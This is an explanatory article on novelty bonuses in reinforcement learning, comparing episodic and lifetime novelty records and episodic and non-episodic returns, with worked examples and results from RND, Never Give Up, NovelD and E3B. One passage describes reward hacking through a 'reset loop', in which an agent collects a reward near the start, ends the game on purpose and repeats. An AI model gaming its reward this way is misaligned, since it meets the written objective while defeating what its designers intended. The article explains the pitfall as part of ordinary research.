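# Resets and episode boundaries in novelty rewards for reinforcement learning

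## Episodes, returns and novelty bonuses

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions through trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the set-up as a loop between an *agent*, which chooses actions, and an *environment*, which returns a new observation after each action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A *novelty bonus* is an extra reward that designers add to encourage the agent to visit situations it has not met before.

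Many environments, especially games, run in episodes that end and start over thousands of times during training. The designer of a novelty bonus has to decide whether each restart clears the learning system's record of what the agent has already seen, and whether novelty the agent finds after a restart counts toward the value of what it did before.

### A game with a key and a far room

In a small example game, the agent begins in a start room, where a key lies on the floor. A locked door leads into a passage lined with pits, and the passage ends at a far room with a treasure. Picking up the key earns 1 point and reaching the treasure earns 10. Every other move earns nothing.

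The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. In this game, it consists of where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The *reward* is the number that follows an action, which in this game is 0, 1 or 10.

An *episode* is one run of the game from the start state to its end. A *reset* then returns the agent to the start room, puts the key back on the floor and locks the door. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, each episode ends in a *terminal state*, after which the environment returns to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random (quoted in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, 2020).

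A *game over* happens when events in the game end the run, such as when the agent falls into a pit or reaches the treasure. A *time-limit cutoff* happens when a step limit ends the run, say after 100 moves, while the agent is still walking around. Designers set these limits so that an agent does not spend too long stuck in an uninteresting corner. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats runs cut off this way as segments of full episodes, because the agent never reached a terminal state.

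What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …

Here r_1 is the reward for the next action, r_2 the reward for the one after that, and so on. Suppose the agent picks up the key with its third action and reaches the treasure with its tenth. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9² × 1 + 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 4.68. With γ = 0.99, the same run has a return of about 10.1, because the treasure's reward is discounted much less.

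The *value function* gives the agent's average return from a given state under a given policy. Just after the agent picks up the key, the treasure is seven actions away, so the return from that point in a successful run is 0.9⁶ × 10, or about 5.31. If the policy gets through the passage half the time and ends in a pit otherwise, the value of that state is about 2.66.

The agent has to estimate these values from play. It could wait for each episode to finish and add up the rewards it received. *Bootstrapping* is quicker. After a single action, the learning algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate of the next state's value, which stands in for the rewards it has not yet observed. For the move that picks up the key, this gives 1 + 0.9 × 2.66, or about 3.39.

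No reward follows a terminal state, so its value is always 0 (*True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*, 2015). The learning target for a step into a terminal state, such as a pit, is therefore the reward for that step alone. The algorithm needs a signal to recognise this case. In a standard set-up, the environment sends an indicator of episode end along with each observation and reward, as OpenAI explains in a blog post on exploration.

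### Why sparse rewards call for a bonus

Bootstrapping spreads knowledge of a reward backwards from where the agent found it, so the agent has to find it first. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If reaching the treasure takes ten moves and only one of four directions is right each time, the agent will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

The first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms with keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent moving at random typically needs a few hundred thousand steps to pick up the first room's key, and a few million to leave that room.

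Researchers call rewards this rare *sparse*. A designer could give points for intermediate progress instead, but as Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, point out, that often takes expert knowledge of the particular task. A novelty bonus takes much less. The agent learns from the sum

r_t = e_t + i_t

where e_t is the *extrinsic reward*, the points that the task itself gives at time t, and i_t is the *intrinsic reward*, or novelty bonus, which the learning system adds when the agent reaches a state that the system judges unfamiliar. Many systems multiply i_t by a weight, so that the designer can set how much novelty matters next to the score. Researchers typically train the agent on the sum and measure its performance on the extrinsic reward alone, as Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, note.

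Adding a novelty bonus changes the reward function, so the policy that maximizes the total reward may not be the best policy for the task. For that reason, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent's local surroundings are well understood. Yuan and colleagues define the bonus weight so that it decays over training.

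### Counting visits

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the *count bonus* is 1/√N(s), so the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 1/2 and the hundredth earns 1/10. In the small game, every episode begins in the same state. If the agent never returns to that state within an episode, the state earns 1/10 in the hundredth episode, while the far room will earn 1 when the agent first reaches it. The count bonus shrinks more slowly than 1/N(s), which researchers have also used. Over a hundred visits to one state, the agent collects a total of about 18.6 with 1/√N(s) and about 5.2 with 1/N(s).

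A low count does not guarantee that the agent has anything to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently commits it to one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and a display then stays dark. In play mode, the display keeps showing digits and colours that follow a known random rule, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. The paper proves that for a count-based bonus over the observations, if the scoring period is at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection, because the varied display keeps the counts lower. The agent therefore passes up the one fact worth learning. The proof covers only policies that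 maximise the bonus exactly, so it does not show what a learning algorithm might learn before reaching such a policy.

Plain counts also work poorly in large environments. Two screen images count as different states if a single pixel differs, so in a game with a rich display nearly every N(s) would stay at 1 and nearly every state would earn the same bonus. *Pseudo-counts* use a model of how probable each observation is, so a state the agent has never visited can have a positive count if it resembles states the agent has visited.

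### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues proposed a different substitute for counting, *random network distillation* (RND). It uses two neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions that turn an image into a short list of numbers. The designer gives the *target network* random settings and never changes them, so its output for a given image is arbitrary but always the same. The *predictor network* learns to reproduce that output, and it trains only on images from states the agent has visited. The bonus is the predictor's error on the state the agent has just reached:

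i_t = ‖predictor(s_{t+1}) − target(s_{t+1})‖²

that is, the differences between the two lists of numbers, squared and added up.

Suppose each network produces two numbers. For the start room, the target gives (0.8, 0.5) and the predictor, after much training on that room, gives (0.7, 0.5). The bonus is 0.1² = 0.01. For the far room, where the predictor has not been trained, the target gives (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor gives (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.2² + 1² = 1.04. As the agent visits the far room many times, the predictor is trained on it too and the bonus shrinks. The error therefore behaves roughly like a count bonus, and nobody has to decide when two images show the same state.

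To check that the error tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits. They mixed zeros with one other digit, varied the proportions and kept the total number of images constant. The more examples of the other digit the predictor trained on, the lower its error on unseen examples of that digit. At least on this simple task, standard training did not make the predictor overgeneralise and copy the target network on every possible input. A good enough predictor might do so, which would leave no bonus anywhere.

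RND's random target avoids a problem with earlier bonuses, which often used the error in predicting the next observation. An agent earning such a bonus can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the static stays unpredictable however long it watches. The RND target is a deterministic function of the observation itself, which removes this source of permanent error. In practice, the method depends on keeping its inputs on a sensible scale. When Yuan and colleagues trained agents on *Super Mario Bros.* without the game's own reward, RND scored zero unless they normalised the images by a running mean and standard deviation.

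### What happens when an episode ends

The count bonus keeps its record of what is familiar in a table of visit counts, and RND keeps its record in the weights of its predictor network. Resetting the game changes neither unless the designer arranges for it.

In the small game, the environment goes back to the start after every fall, treasure or time-limit cutoff, whatever the learning system does.

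**A reset may or may not clear the novelty record.** A *lifetime bonus* measures novelty against everything the agent has seen in training. An *episodic bonus* measures it against the current episode only, so the learning system clears the record at every reset. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) make the same distinction but call lifetime bonuses "global". At the beginning of the hundredth episode, the start state earns 1/10 under a lifetime count and 1 under an episodic count.

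An *episodic return* sums discounted rewards until the episode ends, while a *non-episodic return* continues through the reset into later episodes. They differ in whether the learning target bootstraps across the reset. Suppose the agent falls into a pit, ending the episode, and the estimated value of future novelty from the start room is 2. With an episodic return, the learning target for the fall is just the bonus for that step, whereas with a non-episodic return and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it is the bonus plus 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with non-episodic returns in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, where they describe death as "just another transition".

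The record determines the size of each bonus, and the return determines which bonuses count toward an action's value. A designer can combine any choice of record with any choice of return.

| | Episodic return: the sum stops at the end of the episode | Non-episodic return: the sum continues through the reset |
|---|---|---|
| **Lifetime bonus: record kept** | A state is novel if it is unfamiliar from all of training. Only bonuses in the current episode count toward the value of an action. | A state is novel if it is unfamiliar from all of training. Bonuses in later episodes count too. |
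| **Episodic bonus: record cleared** | A state is novel if it is unfamiliar within the episode. Only bonuses in the current episode count toward the value of an action. | A state is novel if it is unfamiliar within the episode in which the agent meets it. Bonuses in later episodes count too. |

The extrinsic reward doesn't depend on a novelty record, but the designer still has to choose whether its return stops at the end of the episode. A poor choice can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent collects a high reward under the reward function as written without doing what the designer wanted. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues describe a *reset loop* that can occur when the extrinsic return is non-episodic, meaning that it continues across episodes. The agent takes a reward near the start, deliberately ends the game, and repeats. It is easy to make the extrinsic return non-episodic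 by accident. OpenAI describes a bug that did so by zeroing an array, which the researchers noticed only because the value estimates looked oddly periodic.

The original papers use the phrase "episodic intrinsic reward" in two senses. In the RND paper, it refers to the return, which sums bonuses only until the episode ends, while the predictor keeps what it has learned. In *Never Give Up*, it refers to the record, because Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compute the bonus from a memory that starts each episode empty. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) also uses the phrase in this second sense, for a bonus whose table of counts returns to zero at every environment reset.

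Two terms avoid the ambiguity in "episodic intrinsic reward". An "episodic bonus" uses a novelty record that the system clears between episodes, and an "episodic return" is a sum of rewards that stops at the end of the episode. The RND experiments with "episodic intrinsic rewards" combined an episodic return with a lifetime bonus, whose record carries over between episodes. *Never Give Up* uses the phrase for an episodic bonus, but this does not specify where the return stops.

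## When the record of what is familiar is cleared

Clearing the novelty record at every reset changes which behaviour earns the agent the most. Suppose a successful run through the small game crosses 20 different squares, and the episodic bonus is 1 for each square the agent enters for the first time in the episode. The agent earns 20 on its first such run and 20 again on its thousandth. With a lifetime count bonus of 1/√N(s), the first run also earns 20, but the thousandth earns only 20/√1000, or about 0.63. By then the agent earns more by looking for squares it has missed, and once it has found them all, the bonus shrinks everywhere. The episodic bonus, however, keeps rewarding the agent for covering as much ground as possible in each episode, even ground it covered in every earlier episode.

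Many environments generate a new map for every episode, which makes clearing the record each time less wasteful than it would seem in a game that never changes. The standard model for these environments is the *contextual Markov decision process*, in which the environment draws a *context* at each reset, such as the random seed for a maze or one of several hundred simulated houses, and the context fixes the layout. An environment with a single context is a *singleton*. *Montezuma's Revenge* is one, because its rooms are the same in every episode. Henaff and colleagues (2023) point out that when the maps differ, having explored the top-left corner of one map is no reason to skip the top-left corner of the next.

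### Bonuses that use an episodic record

The simplest episodic bonus is the *first-visit indicator*:

b(s) = 1 if N_e(s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here N_e(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s in the current episode, including the present visit. The agent receives 1 the first time it enters a state after a reset and 0 on later visits in that episode.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, combined an episodic count with a reward for changing something in the environment:

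b = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N_e(s_{t+1})

φ(s) stands for the *features* of a state, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from it. The formula reads: take the distance between the features before and after the action, and divide it by the square root of the number of times the agent has been in the new state this episode. The network learns its features partly through an *inverse dynamics model*, which looks at two consecutive observations and predicts the action that the agent took between them. A flickering light does not help with that prediction, so the network has little reason to encode it.

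Opening a door changes the features a lot, so it earns a large bonus. Without the division, the agent could keep earning large bonuses by opening and closing the same door for the rest of the episode. If the distance is 3, the division reduces the bonus from 3 on the first visit to the open-door state to 1.5 on the fourth and 1 on the ninth.

The RIDE bonus does not shrink over the course of training, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel count in its favour. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, count it against RIDE. If the agent can always earn something by opening a door, they argue, the policy it learns will not be the one that maximises the task reward. Their own bonus starts from a lifetime measure of novelty, which does fade:

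b = max[n(s_{t+1}) − α n(s_t), 0] × 1[N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1]

Here n(s) is the RND error for state s, and the last factor is the first-visit indicator. The reward is the new state's lifetime novelty minus α times the old state's, or 0 if that difference is negative. The agent earns it only on its first visit to the new state in the episode. In the paper's tests, α = 0.5 worked best.

In the small game, suppose the RND error is 0.2 in the passage and 1.04 in the far room. Stepping into the far room earns 1.04 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.94. Stepping back earns 0, because 0.2 − 0.5 × 1.04 is negative and negative values are set to zero. Without the first-visit indicator, the agent could ignore the treasure and walk in and out of the far room, earning about 0.94 at each entry until the predictor network had learned the room. The indicator limits the agent to one such reward per episode.

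Zhang and colleagues compared NovelD with plain RND in an environment with four corridors, 40, 10, 30 and 10 squares long, that share an entrance and contain no task reward. RND agents made about 70,000 visits to the second corridor and 26,000 to the fourth, but only about 200 to each of the other two. NovelD agents made between 23,000 and 31,000 visits to every corridor. Unlike RND, NovelD rewards the increase in novelty and also uses an episodic record, so this result alone does not show that the record made the difference. A separate test in *MiniGrid*, a suite of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors, better isolates the record's effect. Adding the first-visit indicator to RND improved its performance, though NovelD still did much better, and NovelD did worse without the indicator.

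Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a stronger dependence on episodic counts in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*. When they removed the counts from RIDE, NovelD and AGAC, all three methods failed to learn on MiniGrid tasks. The original papers had presented the counts as a minor safeguard against the agent going back and forth.

The same researchers also showed where episodic counts fail. In *MiniHack*, a suite of tasks built on the dungeon game *NetHack*, each observation includes a counter of the steps taken so far. Every observation therefore counts as a first visit, the same problem that plain counts have with screen images, and NovelD failed. When the researchers counted only the agent's position, NovelD did very well on navigation tasks but failed on every task that required a skill, such as using a magical object. When they counted only the game's text messages,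 the pattern reversed.

Their alternative, *E3B*, needs no choice of what to count:

b(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), where C = Σ φ(s_i) φ(s_i)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier states of the current episode. λI is a matrix with a small number λ on its diagonal, added so that C has an inverse. C records how far the episode has already covered each direction in the space of features. The bonus calculation splits the current features into components along C's eigenvectors, divides the square of each component by the coverage in that direction, and adds up the results.

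In an example with two features and λ = 0.1, the agent has spent four steps in corridor states with features (1, 0). C therefore has 4.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

- Another corridor state earns 1²/4.1, or about 0.24.
- A state with features (0, 1), which resembles nothing so far, earns 1²/0.1 = 10.
- A state with features (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the corridor, earns 0.6²/4.1 + 0.8²/0.1, or about 6.5.

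After one visit to the state with features (0, 1), the second diagonal entry rises to 1.1, and visiting that state again earns 0.91. At the reset, both entries go back to 0.1, and even a corridor state earns 10 again. This matters later, when the agent can gain reward by restarting on purpose.

If every state had its own feature, the E3B bonus would be roughly one over the number of earlier visits to the state in that episode. In practice, Henaff and colleagues (2022) used between 256 and 1,024 features, learned with an inverse dynamics model as in RIDE. They also tested a version that never reset C, so it measured novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. This version used the same formula and the same method of learning features, but did significantly worse on MiniHack. Of the tests of these four formulas, this one comes closest to changing only the record.

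According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a bonus that measures similarity can't reliably ignore random changes in the display until the episodic memory holds a varied set of states. Until then, the agent tends to earn large bonuses for random or uninformative states and wastes many samples on them.

### A fast record and a slow one

*Never Give Up* keeps two records. The fast one is a memory that starts each episode empty. At every step, a network turns the observation into features, the learning system compares them with the most similar entries in the memory, and then it stores them there. The episodic part of the bonus is roughly

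r_episodic = 1/√(sum of similarities)

The similarity is 1 for an identical entry and falls to about 0.001 for an entry at a typical distance. If the memory holds four entries nearly identical to the current state, the similarities sum to about 4 and the bonus is about 0.5. This is the count bonus described earlier, with near matches counted as repeat visits.

The slow record is an RND predictor, which learns gradually over all of training. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues turn its error into a factor α_t, equal to 1 when the error is average, 2 when it is one standard deviation above average, and so on. The complete bonus is

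i_t = r_episodic × min{max{α_t, 1}, 5}

The agent earns the episodic bonus multiplied by the lifetime factor, which is kept between 1 and 5. Because the factor never falls below 1, lifetime novelty can raise the episodic bonus but not reduce it. If the episodic bonus is 0.5 and the RND error is two standard deviations above average, the agent earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the agent has been in the state thousands of times and the error is below average, the factor is 1 and the agent still earns 0.5.

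The designers set the lower limit so that the agent would return to familiar states in every episode. Once a lifetime bonus for a state has gone, the agent has no incentive to return, even if there are new states beyond it. In the small game, the agent could use up the bonus for the passage by falling into its pits many times before it ever crossed. It would then earn nothing for entering the passage, although that is the only way to the far room. Under *Never Give Up*, the agent can earn a bonus for the passage again in each new episode, so it keeps practising the crossing, but the bonus shrinks as it lingers there within an episode.

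A drawback of a bonus that never fades is that the agent will always be trained partly to find novelty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore trained a family of policies with different weights on the bonus, including zero.

The bonus also makes values harder to predict. The agent earns a large bonus for reaching a square it has not visited this episode and a small one for returning, but the screen looks the same in both cases. The designers therefore gave the network the previous bonus as an input, along with an internal memory of the episode so far. The complete agent averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*. The designers report that no earlier algorithm had scored above zero in that game without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. Because the score comes from the whole system, it does not show how much clearing the record of what is familiar contributed.

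### Fixed maps and changing maps

Henaff and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of record directly. Their main test was *MultiRoom*, a MiniHack task in which the agent must cross a series of rooms to reach a goal. Touching the lava walls ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. An agent without a bonus scored close to 0.

The researchers varied the number of maps from one to unlimited. With three maps, for example, each episode used one of the same three, drawn at random. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N and the episodic bonus was the first-visit indicator. They also tried 1/√N_e as the episodic bonus, but it did worse. Both bonuses counted a chosen feature of the state, either the agent's position on the map or the text message on the screen, instead of the full observation.

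They also ran two other tasks. In *Corridors*, which uses a single map, the agent has to find its way out through a network of corridors with dead ends. In *KeyRoom*, it has to find a key and open a door to reach the exit, and the layout changes in every episode. The scores below are average rewards over five training runs. The last column shows how much the maps have in common, using a measure explained in the next part.

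| Task | Feature counted | Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus | Similarity across maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | position | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| MultiRoom | position | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| MultiRoom | position | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| MultiRoom | position | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| MultiRoom | position | unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Corridors | position | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
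| KeyRoom | message | unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | message | unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

With position counts in MultiRoom, the lifetime bonus was near-perfect with one map and useless with ten, while the episodic bonus stayed between 0.78 and 0.98 with no clear trend. The results were similar in two harder versions of MultiRoom. With locked doors, the lifetime bonus fell from 0.72 on one map to −0.23 on unlimited maps, while the episodic bonus went from 0.95 to 0.93. With moving monsters, the lifetime bonus fell from 0.99 to 0.00, while the episodic bonus barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75.

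In Corridors, the result was reversed. The episodic bonus averaged only 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.68 across the five runs, so it did well in some runs and badly in others. The lifetime bonus succeeded in all five.

In a simpler example of this failure, M corridors all begin at the start state. Each takes T steps to walk, the episode lasts exactly T steps, and only one corridor has a reward at its end. Under the first-visit indicator, an agent that walks straight down any corridor enters a new square at every step and earns a total bonus of T, the most it can get. The bonus therefore gives it no reason to prefer one corridor to another or to change its choice in the next episode. If it settles on one, it has a 1/M chance of having picked the one with the reward, or 10% with ten corridors.

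Under a lifetime count, the agent earns a smaller novelty bonus each time it repeats a choice. After four trips down one corridor, a fifth earns 1/√5, or about 0.45, per square, while an untouched corridor earns 1 per square. With T = 20, the totals are about 8.9 for the fifth trip and 20 for the untouched corridor. The agent switches corridors, switches again as the bonus in the new one shrinks, and eventually walks down the one with the reward.

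This example depends on the episode being short. If the agent had time to walk down every corridor and back, it would earn the most first-visit bonuses by doing so and would find the reward in every episode.

### What the episodes have in common

The message results in the table show that a lifetime bonus can work even when maps change. In MultiRoom with unlimited maps, the lifetime bonus scored 0.00 when it counted positions and 0.99 when it counted messages.

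Henaff and colleagues attribute this to whether the same features are valuable in every episode. In MultiRoom, the goal moves from map to map, so a position next to the goal in one episode may be a dead end in another. But the message "The door opens!" means progress on any map.

To make the idea precise, they use the *optimal value* of a state, the return that the best possible policy would collect from there. For a feature z on a map c, they define

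V_c(z) = the lowest optimal value among the states on map c that have feature z

A feature's score is the lowest value among the states that have it, so a high score means that all of those states have a high value. They then compare pairs of maps by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the same features are valuable in the same proportions on both maps and 0 if no feature is valuable on both. The last column of the table gives the average similarity over random pairs of maps.

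A lifetime bonus sends the agent to one part of the feature space after another, and each part yields no more bonus once it is familiar. If the valuable features are the same on every map, the agent eventually reaches them, collects the task reward and has found a policy that works on every map. If they differ, the agent may have used up the bonus for the top-left corner on earlier maps, so it has no incentive to look there when a later map has its goal in that corner.

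An episodic bonus encourages the agent to cover the entire feature space within each episode. If the agent does, it passes through the valuable part, wherever that is. Covering the whole space is harder to learn, and may be impossible in a short episode, as with the M corridors.

The similarity figures fit the account well. In the five MultiRoom rows with position counts, performance with the lifetime bonus falls steadily as similarity falls from 1.00 to 0.20. In both rows with messages, similarity is at least 0.95 and the lifetime bonus succeeds. Henaff and colleagues caution that it is difficult to predict in general how fast performance will drop. Calculating the similarity also requires the optimal values, which a designer facing an unsolved task does not have. The account can still guide a choice when the designer knows roughly what the episodes share.

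A designer can't pick the right record by looking at the environment alone. In MultiRoom, the choice of feature mattered as much as the choice of record. In larger systems, a network learns the features, so the designer may not know what they represent.

The same trade-off appeared when the agent saw images. In *Habitat*, a simulator of photorealistic building interiors, the building changed from one episode to the next. The researchers trained agents there on the bonus alone and measured how much of an unfamiliar building each agent saw. E3B did well, while RND and another lifetime bonus did poorly. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the rooms are fixed, RND did well and E3B did poorly. The researchers ran each comparison only three times.

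### Multiplying the two bonuses

A designer who does not know how much the episodes share can try to use both records. Henaff and colleagues multiplied their two count bonuses:

b(s) = 1[N_e(s) = 1] × 1/√N(s)

The agent earns the lifetime count bonus only on its first visit to a position in each episode. With the M corridors, the first factor is 1 at every step of a straight walk, so the product equals the lifetime bonus and the agent tries one corridor after another. In MultiRoom with changing maps, if the agent starts in many different places, the lifetime counts grow at about the same rate everywhere. The second factor is then nearly the same for every position, so the agent earns roughly a scaled-down episodic bonus.

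This combined bonus scored 0.83 on MultiRoom with positions and unlimited maps, 0.91 on Corridors, 0.99 on KeyRoom and 0.97 on MultiRoom with messages. One of the single bonuses had scored 0.00 on the first MultiRoom task and 0.10 on Corridors.

The researchers then tested bonuses that do not need a hand-picked feature on 16 MiniHack tasks. They combined E3B with the lifetime bonus from RND, NovelD or AGAC, by either adding or multiplying the two, with five training runs per task. None of the sums meaningfully improved on E3B alone. Multiplying E3B by the RND or NovelD bonus gave a large and statistically significant improvement in the median score and in the average of the middle half of the scores.

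Multiplying the two bonuses likely works better than adding them because the lifetime bonus shrinks over training and the episodic bonus does not. Suppose that late in training, two rooms each have an episodic bonus of 1, but their lifetime bonuses have shrunk to 0.01 and 0.001. The sums are 1.01 and 1.001, so the agent can hardly tell which room is less familiar. The products are 0.01 and 0.001, so the less familiar room is still worth ten times as much. The products are small, but the training procedure divides bonuses by their running standard deviation, which brings them back to a useful size. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain why the sums did worse, because the researchers tried weights from 1 to 100,000 on the lifetime bonus.

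*Never Give Up* also multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifetime factor, but that factor has a lower limit of 1, so lifetime familiarity cannot reduce the bonus. Henaff and colleagues did not test this limit by itself. They combined *Never Give Up*'s nearest-neighbour memory with NovelD's lifetime bonus, and this did considerably worse than the versions with E3B. They suggest that one large-scale feature can dominate the distances between memory entries, whereas E3B rescales each direction automatically.

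Multiplying two bonuses is a compromise that can perform worse than the better bonus alone. In Habitat, the product of E3B and RND beat RND but did not match E3B. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it came close to RND.

### Later comparisons

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, compared eight bonuses on eight MiniGrid tasks with changing maps. RND alone was almost useless, as expected from the 2023 results. An episodic count alone did fairly well on some maps but fell far behind NovelD, which adds lifetime novelty. The bonus from *Never Give Up* did poorly again. Jiang, Liu and colleagues suggest that its designers tailored it to Atari games.

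The best method in this comparison, however, was one with no lifetime term. Jiang and colleagues propose the bonus

b(s_t) = min over earlier states s_k in the episode of d(s_k, s_t)

where d is a learned estimate of how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. The agent earns the shortest of these estimated journeys, so it does best in places that are a long way from everywhere it has been this episode. On the hardest task, it needed about half as much experience as NovelD. The measure also held up when the researchers added random noise to the observations in one task, where NovelD failed completely because every noisy observation counted as new. This complicates the case for combining records. At least in MiniGrid, a better way of telling whether two states are alike gained more than a lifetime term did. Jiang and colleagues designed the winning method, though they also tuned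 its competitors carefully.

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) also used MiniGrid, and found that a lifetime count of states gave the best exploration when the agent received a compact description of the grid. The count's performance dropped sharply when the agent received images instead. The study compared it with a bonus for prediction errors, a bonus for varied actions and a method for learning distinct skills, none of which uses an episodic record. The results show that lifetime counts can work in MiniGrid, but they don't contradict the findings above because they leave open whether an episodic count would have done better.

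Evidence from a very different task supports the corridor argument. In *ELEMENT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot that starts in the middle of an open plane and is rewarded only for exploring. With an episodic bonus alone, the robot kept to a single direction, since walking straight gives the most variety in one episode. With a lifetime bonus alone, it avoided directions it had tried before but never went far in any of them. With both, it spread out from the centre in all directions. A larger weight on the lifetime bonus made it try more directions and travel less far in each.

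Li and colleagues added the two bonuses together, an approach that had brought no benefit on MiniHack. They first rescaled each bonus to lie between 0 and 1, so the lifetime bonus could not become negligible during training. This is consistent with the explanation for why the sums failed on MiniHack, but the tasks and bonuses differ too much to be sure.

Some later work relies on the earlier findings without testing them again. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* uses an episodic count for agents that learn a sequence of tasks, and cites the 2023 study as a reason.

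Malegaonkar and colleagues examine what else an episodic bonus needs in order to help. They tested E3B and NovelD on agents with different kinds of neural memory. In one task, the agent has to find an object near the start, remember it, and choose the matching branch at a distant junction. It sees only the squares right around it, so it has to search for the object. Without a bonus, three of the memory designs did no better than guessing. E3B raised their success rates by 0.42 to 0.48. A fourth design, which had learned the task without a bonus, showed no clear gain. In another task, the agent watches a fixed sequence of ten symbols and has to repeat it backwards. There is nothing to search for, and neither bonus changed any success rate by more than 0.08.

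## When novelty counts past the end of an episode

Two agents that receive the same bonuses for the same states can take very different risks if one agent's return stops at a game over and the other's continues into the next episode.

### The learning target at a game over

The difference comes down to how the learning algorithm uses the *end signal*, the flag that the environment sends when an episode ends. Call the flag d, with d = 1 if the latest action ended the episode and d = 0 otherwise. With an episodic return, the one-step learning target for novelty is

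y_t = i_t + γ (1 − d) V(s_{t+1})

Here V is the estimated value of the bonuses still to come. When the game ends, 1 − d is 0, so only the bonus remains.

With a non-episodic return, the algorithm ignores the flag:

y_t = i_t + γ V(s_{t+1})

After a game over, the next state is the start state s_0 of a new episode, so the target becomes i_t + γ V(s_0).

The two formulas differ only on the last step of an episode, but bootstrapping spreads the difference to earlier states. In the small game, it first changes the value of the square beside a pit, then the square before that, and eventually every state from which the agent might fall.

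*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses a target without the flag. It adds a weighted RND bonus to the task reward and bootstraps from the next state on every step. Because a single value estimate covers both rewards, this target cannot end one return at a game over and continue the other. Doing so requires separate estimates, which a later section covers.

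### What a game over costs

Suppose an action can either end the game or leave the agent alive in state s′, and it earns the same immediate bonus i in both cases. The cost of a game over is the target for surviving minus the target for dying. With an episodic return, it is

[i + γ V(s′)] − i = γ V(s′)

and with a non-episodic return, it is

[i + γ V(s′)] − [i + γ V(s_0)] = γ [V(s′) − V(s_0)]

When an episode ends, an agent with an episodic return loses all the novelty reward it could still have collected. A non-episodic return also counts novelty found after the reset, so the agent loses only the difference between the reward from continuing and the reward from starting again.

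In the small game, suppose the far side of a pit is worth 5 in future novelty and the start room is worth 2. With γ = 0.9, falling in lowers the return by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if the return is episodic and by 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 2.7 if it is non-episodic. Using the same values of V for both returns is a simplification, because a non-episodic value also includes what the agent finds in later episodes. Switching to a non-episodic return therefore usually raises V(s′), in addition to adding the start state's value to the outcome of dying.

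How much the choice matters depends on the value of the start state. If the agent can find nothing new from the start, V(s_0) is 0 and the two formulas agree. If the start state is worth as much as s′, a non-episodic agent loses nothing by dying. If it is worth more, the agent gains by dying, and the next section shows when this makes deliberate restarting worthwhile.

### Alice and the secret room

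In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues argue for the non-episodic return with the example of Alice, a video game player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably fail and get a game over, but her curiosity will be well rewarded if she succeeds. An episodic agent in her place would count its future return after a game over as zero, which might make it too cautious. Alice really loses only the time it takes to replay the beginning, which bores her because she knows it well.

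Suppose the jump succeeds 20% of the time, and success leads to a state worth 10. Playing safe is worth 3, and the start state is worth 2. For simplicity, these values are the same under both returns.

- Under the episodic return, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.0. That is less than 3, so the agent plays safe.
- Under the non-episodic return, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. That is more than 3, so the agent jumps.

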